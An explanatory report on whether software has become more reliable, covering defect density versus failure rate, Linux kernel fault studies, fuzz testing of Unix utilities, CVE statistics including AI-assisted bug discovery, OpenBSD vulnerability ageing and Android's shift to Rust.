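# Has software become more reliable, and how far should critical systems rely on code written by AI?

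## What does software reliability mean, and how is it measured?

Software reliability is the probability that a program will run without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) takes this definition from a 1991 American standard, and most of the field uses something close to it. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where it had become urgent in the 1950s because vacuum tubes were unreliable. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) dates the first reliability model for software to 1967. In 1968, a NATO conference on the new subject of "software engineering" held a separate session on reliability, and participants described late, bug-ridden systems that they never expected to become satisfactory.

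Programs now control aircraft, trains and payments, and language models write a good deal of new code. Have programs become more reliable over the past four decades, and does AI-written code (code that a language model generates, even if a person edits it afterwards) change the trend? The answer depends on what one counts, so someone who thinks software is improving and someone who thinks it is getting worse can both be right.

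### From a mistake to a failure

Suppose a public library lends books for 14 days and charges a fine for each day a book is late. When a reader borrows a book, a small program calculates and stores the due date. When the book comes back, the program compares the due date with the return date and prints any fine. The programmer forgot about leap years, so the program always counts 28 days in February.

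The forgetting was a mistake that left a defect (also called a fault or a bug), which is something wrong in a program's code or design that can make it behave wrongly. Most of the time this defect has no effect. Suppose, though, that a reader borrows a novel on 20 February 2028. The book is due on 5 March, but the program stores 6 March. Specialists call this wrong value an error. If the reader returns the novel on 1 March, she owes nothing under either date, and the wrong value disappears with the loan record. If she returns it on 8 March, the program charges her for two days instead of three. This is a failure, an occasion when running software does not do what it should.

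Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out this chain of fault, error and failure in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They call a fault dormant until some input activates it, and stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. The library's defect, which is latent until somebody finds it, produces a wrong date only for loans that start between 15 and 29 February of a leap year, or 15 days in every 1,461.

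A program's specification states what the program should do, in prose or in a formal language. The specification can also be wrong. For example, the specification for a library's program might omit the case where a book is due on a day the library is closed. The program then follows its specification and fines a reader who could not return the book that day. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too. Such cases may be common. Chillarege (2024), in *Software Reliability*, estimates that over 90% of software trouble tickets may need no change to the code, because the remedy lies in data, configuration, documentation or the user interface. He bases this figure on long experience with service teams and gives no count to support it.

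Other defects matter because an attacker can use them to break a system's security. These are called vulnerabilities. Suppose the library program reserves 40 characters for a reader's name and never checks the length. Ordinary readers will not notice, but an attacker who types a very long name can overwrite the neighbouring memory with characters he chooses, and may be able to take over the machine. The missing check violates memory safety, the property that a program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use.

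### Defect density and failure rate

Defect density is the number of defects, known or estimated, per thousand lines of code. Failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation under a stated pattern of use. For software that acts only when called on, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, engineers state the rate per demand instead. Defect density describes a program's code rather than its behaviour in use, so nobody can compute either measure from the other alone.

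Two invented programs of 10,000 lines each show why. Assume that every run which reaches a defect fails, and that no run reaches two.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 20 | 5 |
| Defects per thousand lines | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| How often a run reaches them | each of the 20 once in 1,000,000 runs | one of them once in 1,000 runs, the other four once in 1,000,000 each |
| Failures per million runs | 20 | 1,004 |

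Program A has four times as many defects as program B, but B fails fifty times as often. Repairs also affect defect density and failure rate very differently. If B's owners fix the one defect in frequently used code, failures drop from 1,004 per million runs to 4, while defect density falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. If A's owners fix ten of their twenty defects, they halve the density but prevent only ten failures per million runs.

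Faults in real systems can differ widely in how often they cause failures. In *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, Hatton (2001) describes a 1984 study by Ed Adams at IBM in which around 2% of the faults caused most of the observed failures, while a third caused failures so rarely that in practice they never did. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even a trustworthy count of the remaining faults would not be enough to determine a program's reliability, because one would also have to know how much each fault contributes to its unreliability.

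Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report that in two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. Their explanation is that testing had removed the faults from those modules, while the modules that seemed fault-free had perhaps not been tested properly. They had no data on testing effort, so this is a plausible conjecture about one system. An engineer on a mailing list for safety specialists later asked whether any scientific paper links defect density to frequency of failure. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, replied that claims based on defect-density data had turned out to be flawed, which leaves the link unproven but not refuted.

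### The reliability formula

If the failure rate is a constant, λ, then the reliability over a time t is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

The formula comes from dividing a period of length t into short stretches of length Δt. The chance of a failure in each stretch is about λΔt, so the chance of getting through it without one is about 1 − λΔt. The chance of getting through all t/Δt stretches is then about (1 − λΔt)^(t/Δt), which approaches exp(−λt) as the stretches shrink. The mean time to failure is 1/λ.

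*Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, works through an example with a failure rate of λ = 0.01 per hour and a running time of t = 100 hours. The reliability is R = exp(−λt) = exp(−1), or about 0.37, so 63% of runs will fail before 100 hours, even though that is the mean time to failure. Over an eight-hour shift, the same program has a reliability of exp(−0.08), or about 0.92.

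Given the same input and internal state, the library program prints the same fine every time, and it does not wear out. For these reasons Michael Holloway, in the thread that Jones joined, called the phrase "software reliability" meaningless at best. Littlewood and Strigini use probability because nobody knows which inputs will come next, or which untried inputs would trigger a fault (anyone who knew could fix it). Another engineer in the thread, Thierry Coq, objected that this measures randomness in the environment and none in the software. That seems right, and it is why the definition names an environment.

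Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as its inputs and their relative frequencies. They say the failure rate λ stays constant only while both the software and its operational profile stay unchanged, as with software permanently installed in a computer terminal. The library program's leap-year defect, for example, causes no failures in 2027, but in the second half of February 2028 the program stores a wrong date for every loan. The code is the same in both periods but the inputs differ, so a failure rate measured in one is useless for predicting failures in the other. The National Research Council, in *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), tells buyers of defence systems that developers can count faults before they deploy a program, but cannot directly measure how prone it is to fail.

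Repairs also change λ. Musa and Ackerman follow one system through 98 test failures, during which its estimated failure rate fell from about 13 per hour of processor time to about 0.85, with 95% confidence that the final rate was no higher than 1.47. They insist on processor time because a program cannot fail when it is not running. A count of failures therefore gives no rate without the hours of use, which are often missing. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2000 that reliability data for critical systems are rarely published and that data for ordinary commercial software are much harder to find.

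### Why old and new programs are hard to compare

The number of known defects in a program depends on how hard people look for them. Through 2025 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped between 20 and 30 security fixes in a typical month. In April 2026 it shipped 423. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes most of the increase to a pipeline in which AI models search the code for security bugs and write test cases to demonstrate them. One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20. The number of latent defects in Firefox presumably fell as discoveries rose, since engineers were fixing what they found. This is not certain, because repairs can also be faulty, and Hatton cites experiments in which one correction in seven was.

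Differences in how software makers record bugs also distort security statistics. Many of these statistics count CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. For Firefox 150, Mozilla filed most of the bugs its own staff had found under three CVEs, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. Some other browser makers file no CVEs for bugs they find themselves.

Fault counts from ordinary bug trackers are no more accurate. Jones mentions a study in which 43% of the reported faults were really requests for enhancements, and another in which developers dealt with the most important faults by email, outside the tracker. The counts also depend on how people use a program. The Shape of Code's *One code path dominates method execution* (2025) suggests that reported faults cluster in a small part of a program because users exercise only a small part of it. The blog's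 author concedes that he has very little supporting data. If he is right, a popular program will collect more reports than an obscure one of the same quality.

Lines of code are also an inconsistent unit of program size. Fenton and Neil point out that a line of assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, is not comparable with a line of a high-level language in effort, function or complexity. Suppose a task takes 500 lines in assembly and 50 in a modern language, and each version contains one defect. The densities are 2 and 20 defects per thousand lines, so the modern version appears ten times worse even though it does the same task with the same number of defects. Researchers devised a measure called function points to size a program by what it does, whatever the language. Fenton and Neil judge it very hard to apply properly, and think lines of code remain in use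 because they are easy to compute and picture.

The software's job also changes over time. Littlewood and Strigini describe designers using software for tasks that older technology could not do, such as flying unstable aircraft or adjusting the safe distance between moving trains. People traditionally regarded air traffic control software as non-critical because controllers could take over by hand, but growing traffic has been making that harder. If the failure rate were the same in 2025 as in 1985, the engineering might therefore be much better, yet failures might still put more people in danger. Even a program that nobody changes can become less fit for its purpose. Martyn Thomas, another participant in the 2020 thread, remarked that software fit for its purpose one year may not be fit the next, and added that he had watched maintenance gradually raise the fault density of major systems.

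None of these problems has a general solution. The most useful comparisons keep as much as possible the same, including the kind of program, the method of finding bugs and the rule for counting them.

### How people find defects

In code review, someone other than the author reads the code. A reviewer who sees a fixed 28 in a table of month lengths may spot the library's defect at once. Hatton has no doubt that inspection is effective compared with testing. He also notes that many of the faults reviewers find would never have caused a failure while the program was in use, so review may reduce defects more than it reduces the failures users experience.

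Testers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the specification. To catch the leap-year defect, a tester has to think of trying a loan in late February of the right year. Only trivial programs can be tested on every possible input, and Musa and Ackerman point out that a single bit among thousands may separate an input that works from one that does not. Cusick records that at the 1968 conference the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called testing "a very inefficient way" to convince oneself that a program is correct. Testers can estimate the failure rate by drawing inputs in the proportions of the operational profile, but the tests become impossibly long when the rate is very low.

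Fuzz testing means running a program on large amounts of random or mutated input to see whether it crashes or hangs. A fuzzer would probably find the unchecked name field quickly. It would never find the leap-year defect, because a wrong fine does not make the program crash or hang. Fuzzers can also miss bugs that do cause crashes. For years they missed one on Mozilla's list that occurs only when a table has more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzing requires no knowledge of what a program is for, so researchers can repeat it almost unchanged on programs from different decades.

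Static analysis automatically checks code for possible defects without running it. A good tool would flag the name field. The usual drawback is false alarms, which is why Mozilla's early trials of language models as static analysers did not scale. Complexity also limits these tools. Littlewood and Strigini describe what was probably the largest analysis done with one such tool, on the safety software of the Sizewell nuclear reactor in England. The analysts found some problems, reportedly none with safety implications, but parts of the system were too complex for the tool to handle.

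Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, meets a formal specification. The proof covers every input, including 29 February, but only the behaviour that the specification states. If the specification also gives February 28 days, the proof will succeed and the fines will still be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini add that proving one class of fault absent ought to increase confidence in a program, but nobody could say, except informally, by how much.

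### Five questions in place of one

"Has software become more reliable?" is really several questions, and the answers need not agree.

- Do programs contain fewer defects per line?
- Do they contain fewer defects in total? If density halves while programs grow tenfold, the total rises fivefold.
- Do they contain fewer vulnerabilities? Even here a count needs care. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150 as high in severity, yet one such bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, because an attacker has to get through several layers of defence.
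- Do they fail less often in service, per hour or per demand?
- Do their failures do less harm? That depends on what the software controls, and on whether a person or a backup system catches the failure in time.

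## Do programs contain fewer defects per line than they used to?

Defects per line fell for a time in at least one large program. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory and communicates with hardware, the density of certain defects fell by more than half between 2003 and 2011, after roughly doubling in the seven years before 2001. Evidence for the years since 2011 comes mostly from developers' records of their own repairs, which are harder to interpret. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin have tested small command-line programs with random characters since 1988, and those programs show no clear change since the mid-1990s.

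### The same checks on many versions of Linux

Chou, Yang and colleagues made the first measurement of this kind in *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001). They used a set of automatic checkers, each of which looked for one way of breaking a rule of kernel programming. One rule forbids code to use memory that it has already given back. Some functions return a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, when they fail, and another rule requires the caller to test for this before using the result. From version 1.0 in 1994 to version 2.4.1 in 2001, the Linux kernel's code grew by a factor of more than 17 and the number of faults the checkers found grew by a factor of more than 33, so the number of faults per line rose by a factor of about 1.9.

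Chou's group never released its checkers, so Palix, Thomas and colleagues rebuilt them from the published descriptions for *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014). They ran the checkers on every version from 2.6.0 to 3.0 and got 51,449 reports. Linking reports of the same fault across successive versions left 5,169 separate ones. After checking these by hand, they judged 3,146 to be real faults. Because the same people applied the same rules to every version, the comparison avoids most of the problems with ordinary bug counts.

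They also ran the rebuilt checkers on version 2.4.1 to compare them with the originals. They found 569 faults where Chou's group had reported about 1,000, probably because the two groups used different definitions and examined different sets of files. The two sets of counts therefore shouldn't be combined, and the series below uses only the rebuilt checkers. The counts for the first two versions are published figures, and the rest are calculated from the published code sizes and percentages.

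| Version | Released | Faults found | Faults per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.1 | 2001 | 569 | 0.27 |
| 2.6.0 | December 2003 | 751 | about 0.21 |
| 3.0 | July 2011 | about 845 | just under 0.09 |

Between Linux 2.6.0 and 3.0, the code grew by 160% and the number of faults by 12.5%, so the number of faults per line fell by 57%. Because lines of code are an inconsistent unit, Palix and colleagues also counted the places where each kind of fault could occur, such as calls to functions that may return a null pointer. The code had 27 to 30 such places per thousand lines throughout the period, so the share that were faulty also fell.

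Developers kept introducing these faults, at an increasing rate. The published totals imply that they added about 2,400 between versions 2.6.0 and 3.0 and removed about 2,300. Fault density fell because the kernel gained a lot of code while the number of faults barely grew.

Part of the explanation may be that people had learned where to look for faults. In version 2.4.1, the rate of one kind of locking fault was about eight times as high in drivers (the code that operates particular devices) as in the rest of the kernel. Chou's group had published a similar ratio, which set off years of research on driver reliability. By version 2.6.19, the overall fault rate of drivers was no worse than average, and code for particular types of processor had become the part of the kernel with the highest rate. Automatic tools probably contributed less. Developers used them, but Palix and colleagues judge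 that they had little effect on these kinds of fault, many of which survived for years although a tool could have found them.

The checkers covered about a dozen kinds of fault, all recognisable from the pattern of the code. They did not cover memory leaks, most timing faults between operations that run at once, or plain logic errors like the library program's 28-day February. The figure of 0.09 faults per thousand lines is therefore far below the density of all defects, and the density of the other kinds could have changed differently over time. Many of the faults found were also minor. Palix and colleagues thought the three most common kinds were likely to crash or hang the system only in exceptional conditions.

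### How long a fault survives

A fault in Linux 2.6 lasted two and a half to three years on average, with a median of about two years. Estimating this takes some care, because some faults were already there when the study began and others were still there when it ended. Leaving out the survivors would make lifetimes look too short. Palix and colleagues used a standard method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which works age by age. Suppose that 100 faults are under observation at the age of one year, and that developers fix 20 of them during the following year. Then 80% survive that year. The chance of surviving to a given age is the product of such shares:

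S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)…

Here n is the number of faults still under observation at each age up to t, and d is the number that developers fix at that age. A fault still present when the study ends counts in n only up to its last observed age. The researchers didn't know the ages of faults already present in 2.6.0, so they tried several assumptions, which changed the average by up to about a year.

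Faults likely to have a visible effect when the code ran lasted the shortest time, in some cases about a year. How easy a fault was to find in the code made little difference to how long it lasted. Developers evidently fixed the faults that caused obvious trouble and left less noticeable ones in place, so the defects that remain in an old program are probably less troublesome on average than those already removed.

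For later years there is a record that covers every kind of bug. Since late 2013, kernel developers who fix a bug have increasingly named the commit (the recorded change to the code) that introduced it, in a line called a Fixes tag. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, used these tags to compare the number of bugs later traced to each release with the number of older bugs that release fixed. The number traced to each release levelled out at about 1,200 to 1,400, although the amount of new code was growing. If that count is roughly complete, developers were introducing fewer bugs per new line.

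From about version 5.0, released in 2019, fixes seemed to outnumber new bugs. Corbet warned that this was partly an illusion, because people had not yet found all the bugs in recent releases. When he repeated the count in *Development statistics for 6.17* (2025), version 5.0 turned out to have introduced more bugs than it fixed, and the point where fixes overtook new bugs had moved to version 5.8. That point had moved by only eight releases, although 16 had come out between the two counts. Corbet suggests, admitting to some handwaving, that developers may one day be able to say with confidence that a given release fixed more bugs than it introduced.

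Some of the bugs that Linux developers are fixing are very old. Linux moved to the version-control system Git in April 2005, and its first Git commit contains all the earlier code. Developers had traced the bugs behind 355 fixes to that commit by December 2022, and behind 657 by September 2025, so in less than three years they made about 300 fixes for bugs that were at least 17 years old.

The blog post *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel*, on The Shape of Code, uses a log of 90,760 fixes to describe how such discoveries accumulate. Of the fixes that came after a release, 42% arrived within 200 days. After that, the total grew roughly as the cube root of the time since release, so it doubled when that time grew eightfold. A release with 500 fixes after 200 days would have about 1,000 after 1,600 days, or 4.4 years. The total keeps rising under this pattern, and no release in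 the log is old enough for its count to be final.

This makes it hard to tell whether developers now find bugs sooner. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 tagged bugs and found a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. These are shorter than the lifetimes in Linux 2.6, but she averaged only over bugs that someone had already fixed. She also reports that developers found 31% of the bugs introduced in 2014 within a year, 54% of those from 2018 and 69% of those from 2022, and she calls this real progress. Some of it may be. However, each percentage is a share of the bugs known so far. For 2022, 69% of 11,090 is about 7,650 bugs. If another 3,100 bugs from that year come to light, the share will drop to 54%, the present figure for 2018. (That figure may drop too.)

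The tags have other weaknesses. Qu, whose article on an investor's blog also promotes a bug-predicting tool she built, estimates that only 28% of the commits that mention a fix have a tag. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) caution that the dates when vulnerabilities entered the kernel are approximate, because developers reorganise code and merge commits. Bug lifetimes can also shorten even if people write code no more carefully. *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (2024), for example, reports that between 2021 and 2024 developers became quicker at fixing regressions, bugs that break something that used to work.

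More recently, AI has intensified the search for defects. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that vulnerabilities discovered per kernel release rose from around 500 at version 6.9 to nearly 2,000 at version 7.2, and attributes the rise to AI bug hunters. As with Firefox, people are probably finding defects that were already there.

### Thirty years of random input

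The Wisconsin researchers measure something simpler, the share of programs with at least one defect that random input can trigger. They test utilities, the small programs that come with an operating system and do jobs such as sorting text or compiling code. They use the simplest form of fuzz testing, in which a utility fails if a stream of random characters makes it crash or hang. The figures for 1990 and 1995 come from *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995), and the later ones from *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021), which covers versions from around 2019.

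| Study | System | Utilities that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Commercial versions of Unix | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Seven commercial versions of Unix | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Linux | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| 1995 | GNU, a free set of utilities | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| 2006 | MacOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 9 of 74 (12%) |
| 2020 | MacOS | 12 of 76 (16%) |
| 2020 | FreeBSD, a free version of Unix | 15 of 78 (19%) |

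The best comparison in the series is between 1990 and 1995, because the researchers tested systems from three of the same vendors and reused the same random streams along with new ones. The share of failing utilities fell from 29% to 23% on Sun's system, from 33% to 18% on Hewlett-Packard's and from 24% to 20% on IBM's. Across the three systems, it fell from 29% (58 of 198) to 20% (46 of 228). About 40% of the bugs from 1990 were still there in 1995 in exactly the same form, even though the researchers had published the location of each bug they could identify, down to the line of code, and people had downloaded the tools and bug lists more than 2,000 times.

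After the 2020 tests, Miller, Zhang and Heymann concluded that things had at least not got better. On Linux the failure rate had gone from 9% to 12%, but this rise may easily be chance. Treat the 74 utilities as a sample from a larger population in which a fraction p would fail. The 95% interval contains every p for which 9 failures out of 74 would be unsurprising, that is, every p that satisfies

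|9/74 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/74).

Solving for p gives a range from about 6.5% to 21.5%. The same calculation for 5 failures out of 55 gives about 4% to 20%, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, samples of this size would differ by three percentage points or more over half the time. The tests are therefore compatible with a large improvement on Linux and also with a large deterioration. (The utilities are not really a random sample, which adds further uncertainty.)

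The inputs were also larger in 2020, when some files held around 100 million characters, than in the earlier studies, where the largest input was 100 kilobytes. Three of the nine Linux programs that failed (the assembler, a calculator and a debugger) failed only on these larger inputs. Without them the count is 6 of 74, or 8%, slightly below the 1995 figure. Some of the hangs also depended on the researchers' definition, which covered any run of more than 300 seconds unless the program was merely waiting for input. The calculator, for example, was computing a square root to an enormous number of digits and finished after six hours.

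The programs also differed, because newer ones had replaced some of the old utilities and Linux had offered fewer utilities in 1995. Five utilities that had failed in earlier studies failed again in 2020, but none for the same reason as before. Several old types of mistake had disappeared, including the use of input functions that cannot limit how much they read. Overrunning the end of an array was still common, and the researchers saw a new type of failure in long loops that had become too complicated for their programmers to follow. Some bugs dated from 1994 and others from as recently as 2019.

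The failure rate is measured per program, not per line, so it can stay flat while defect density falls if programs get longer. Suppose a program has L thousand lines and an average of d defects of the relevant kind per thousand lines, scattered at random. Its chance of containing at least one is 1 − exp(−dL). If dL is 0.13, the chance is about 12%, and it stays the same if the density halves while the length doubles. The researchers did not measure program size, but the utilities may well have grown in this way, since the researchers complain that features were added without anyone tidying the code.

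They also ran a small test of utilities rewritten in Rust, a newer programming language designed to prevent the memory errors that are common in C. Of 14 Rust utilities, 3 hung, compared with 1 of the standard versions of the same 14, but the sample is too small for the difference to mean much. None of the Rust programs crashed, as one would hope. At least two of the three hangs were actually very slow algorithms, which Rust does not prevent. One program would have needed about 155 hours to process a single line of 93 million characters. Google's experience with Rust in Android is much better evidence about memory errors, and researchers have since used fuzz testing on utilities written by AI.

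### Figures from industry

Companies have gathered data on many more programs than academic researchers have, but usually to sell something. Coverity, whose static analyser grew out of the tool that Chou's group built, has scanned many open-source projects, and the US Department of Homeland Security paid for that work between 2006 and 2009. According to Palix and colleagues, users of the analyser had to agree not to publish information about its results, which made independent checks difficult.

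Even honest scans of this sort tend to show improvement. Suppose a program has 100 defects and the scanner can detect 20 of them. If the developers fix all 20, the measured defect density falls to zero, while the true density falls by only a fifth. Projects that sign up for scans are also likely to have developers who care about defects and act on the reports. Improvements to the company's scanner create a bias in the other direction, because they make old code appear to get worse.

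QSM, a firm that sells tools for estimating the cost and duration of software projects, keeps a database of completed projects, largely from organisations it has worked with. An organisation that keeps good enough records to contribute is probably better run than most, and a project that collapsed halfway is unlikely to be included. The database also counts only the defects that people found, and that number depends on how much they tested. The data may be useful for planning a similar project, but data from either company are much weaker evidence of a trend in software generally than the kernel study, whose checkers and results were published.

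### Lower density, more defects

The evidence tentatively suggests that the Linux kernel has fewer defects per line than it did in the early 2000s. The fall up to 2011 is well documented for a dozen kinds of fault. The number of new bugs per release has stayed level, which hints that the fall continued, but that count is incomplete. The kernel is unusually closely watched, and there is little reason to assume that payroll systems or the software in cars improved in the same way.

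People who run a program are exposed to all its defects, however many lines they are spread over. If a program grows by a factor g, its defects per line must fall by a fraction 1 − 1/g to keep the total constant. The Linux kernel grew by a factor of 2.6 between versions 2.6.0 and 3.0, so its defect density had to fall by 1 − 1/2.6, or about 62%. It fell by 57%, so the number of faults still rose, from 751 to about 845. The kernel has kept growing, and Przymus and colleagues put it at over 40 million lines in October 2025.

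No computer runs all of that code, because most of it supports devices and processors that any one machine lacks. In version 2.4.1, the default configuration for an ordinary PC used about 175,000 of the kernel's 2.09 million lines, or 8%. In version 3.0, Palix and colleagues found lower rates of most kinds of fault in the files included in a very full PC configuration than in the rest of the kernel. They suggest that code gets more scrutiny when many people compile and run it. Ordinary users were therefore probably exposed to only a small share of the 845 faults, while people with unusual hardware may have been running code with more faults per line than the average.

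## Have security vulnerabilities become rarer?

Security vulnerabilities have become rarer in some software. Android's newer code, written in the language Rust, has far fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. The oldest parts of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, yielded fewer vulnerabilities over time. Nobody knows whether vulnerabilities have become rarer in software generally. The public catalogue added more than twice as many in 2026 as in 2025, but much of the rise seems to come from better searching and fuller recording, so it does not show that programs became less secure.

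### What the CVE totals count

The catalogue gained 14,287 CVEs in 2020 and about 47,800 in 2025, according to the monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In 2026 it had gained about 109,300 by 5 December.

A flaw becomes a CVE when somebody reports it and an authorised organisation gives it a number. Most of these organisations are software makers, and they follow different rules. The Linux kernel team began assigning its own numbers in February 2024, on the principle that any bug could be a security bug. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, notes that the team was the third-largest source of CVEs in 2025 and acknowledges that some of its CVEs are not vulnerabilities. Mozilla lowers the total by grouping several bugs under one CVE. Firefox 150 fixed several hundred bugs, but its security advisory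 lists only 41 CVEs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The same amount of repair work can therefore add hundreds of CVEs in one project and only a few in another.

The best account of the rise in early 2026 comes from people who forecast it. FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicts the number of CVEs each year. In May one of its forecasters, Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, compared January to April with the same months of 2025. He traced most of the unexpected growth to two organisations:

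- GitHub, a site where developers share code, went from 785 CVEs to 4,313. It had enlarged its team and was giving CVE numbers to old advisories that had existed only in its own database.
- VulnCheck, a security company, went from 26 to 837. It had taken on the job of numbering vulnerabilities that no other organisation had claimed.

Many of these entries were new to the catalogue but not newly discovered. Gamblin concluded that the underlying rate of software defects had not risen by 46% in four months. He put AI's share of all CVEs below 1%, though he expected AI to matter more later in the year. FIRST gave AI more weight in its June update. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises the update as attributing the surge to AI-assisted discovery and wider cataloguing.

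The 46% figure is measured against the lower of two February forecasts attributed to FIRST. The one FIRST announced had a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reported at the time. Gamblin's comparison uses 43,757, the sum of twelve monthly forecasts. The 20,293 CVEs he counted through April were 46% above the monthly forecasts for that period. News reports then attached the percentage to the higher figure. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, for example, gives the 46% overshoot alongside the median of 59,427. Spread evenly over the year, 59,427 would mean 19,809 CVEs by the end of April, so the real count was only about 2% above that pace. The lower forecast also implied that the total would fall from its 2025 level, so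 almost any growth would have looked like a surprise.

The 2026 CVE total passed the revised forecast of about 66,000 in September. Later that month Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported a projection of 96,000, which the total passed in November. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recorded that milestone on 18 November. If December continues at November's pace, the total will exceed the upper bound of FIRST's original 90% interval around 20 December.

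Gamblin's explanation covers the months up to April, when the monthly count was about 5,600. His revised model projected 5,593 for November, but the actual count was 17,223. GitHub's backlog is unlikely to account for most of that difference, since he expected its growth to level off as the old advisories ran out.

The extra entries are not mostly trivial, either. In Epoch AI's counts, the share of CVEs rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 50% in the first eleven months of 2026, although Gamblin describes most of the early growth as low-severity advisories. These ratings describe how much damage a flaw could do, and usually come from the organisation that reports it. Independent checking has become less complete. NIST (2026), which runs the US national vulnerability database, analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since April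 2026 it has concentrated on the most critical ones.

A better guide to danger is whether attackers use a flaw. In the spring, FIRST's forecasters found that the number of CVEs that had already been exploited, or that a standard scoring system gave more than a 10% chance of exploitation, had stayed roughly flat. By the end of August, according to Greig, Google's threat researchers had counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities for the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is a rise of about two-thirds per month, slightly less than the rise of about four-fifths in the number of CVEs per month.

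### Do old programs get safer?

Code should become safer with age if developers keep fixing its flaws and otherwise leave it alone, unless it has so many flaws that the repairs make no noticeable difference. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had found no convincing decline in vulnerability reports for three of the four operating systems he studied, which led him to question whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities did society any good. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter examined whether OpenBSD had become safer with age. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably would not either.

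They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one by hand to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3, where the study began. That is roughly the number one would expect from the amount of old code, since at least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since version 2.3.

The old flaws did become rarer. Reports of vulnerabilities dating from version 2.3 or earlier fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The researchers fitted seven models of how discoveries slow down as people remove defects, and only one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the rate of reports fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024, and people found about 68% of the roughly 129 original vulnerabilities, leaving about 40 at the end.

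The 62% figure understates this improvement because it includes the early years, when nearly all the code was old. In the published table, 15 of the 33 vulnerabilities reported in the last five of the fifteen release periods came from the original code, which then made up 61% to 65% of the lines. The original code therefore had about half as many reports per line as the newer code. However, the numbers are small, and some of the newer code performed security functions, which people search more closely for flaws.

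Improvement was slow even here. The median lifetime of the original vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years, and any still undiscovered would lengthen it. A fall in reports can also mean fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter could not correct for this because vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill.

Google has made a stronger claim about age. Its 2024 post *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The estimate follows from how long vulnerabilities last. If they disappear at a constant rate and survive for L years on average, the share left after t years is

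exp(−t/L).

If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, the share left after five years is exp(−2), or about 14%, a 7.4-fold fall. An average lifetime of about 4.1 years gives the 3.4-fold fall.

The weak point is the assumption of a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models did not fit the data from OpenBSD. Google's averages, like Qu's for Linux bugs, cover only flaws that somebody has found. If better tools now uncover many flaws that are ten or twenty years old, the average lifetime will rise and the apparent benefit of age will shrink. With an average lifetime of eight years, new code would have only about 1.9 times as many flaws as the same amount of five-year-old code.

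### Android's move to Rust

If most vulnerabilities are in new code, a company can prevent many of them by changing how it writes new code, without rewriting its old programs. Google did this with Android. It left most of the existing C and C++ in place and wrote more and more of its new low-level code in Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. By 2025, after subtracting deleted lines, Google's Android engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

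Memory-safety flaws made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2021. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. This share can fall because other vulnerabilities become more common, so the number of memory-safety flaws per line of code is more informative. Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 per million lines of Android's C and C++, and 0.2 per million lines of its Rust.

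The Rust figure is based on a single near miss in about 5 million lines. The flaw, in the image decoder CrabbyAVIF, would have let a program write past the end of a block of memory. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting it anyway.

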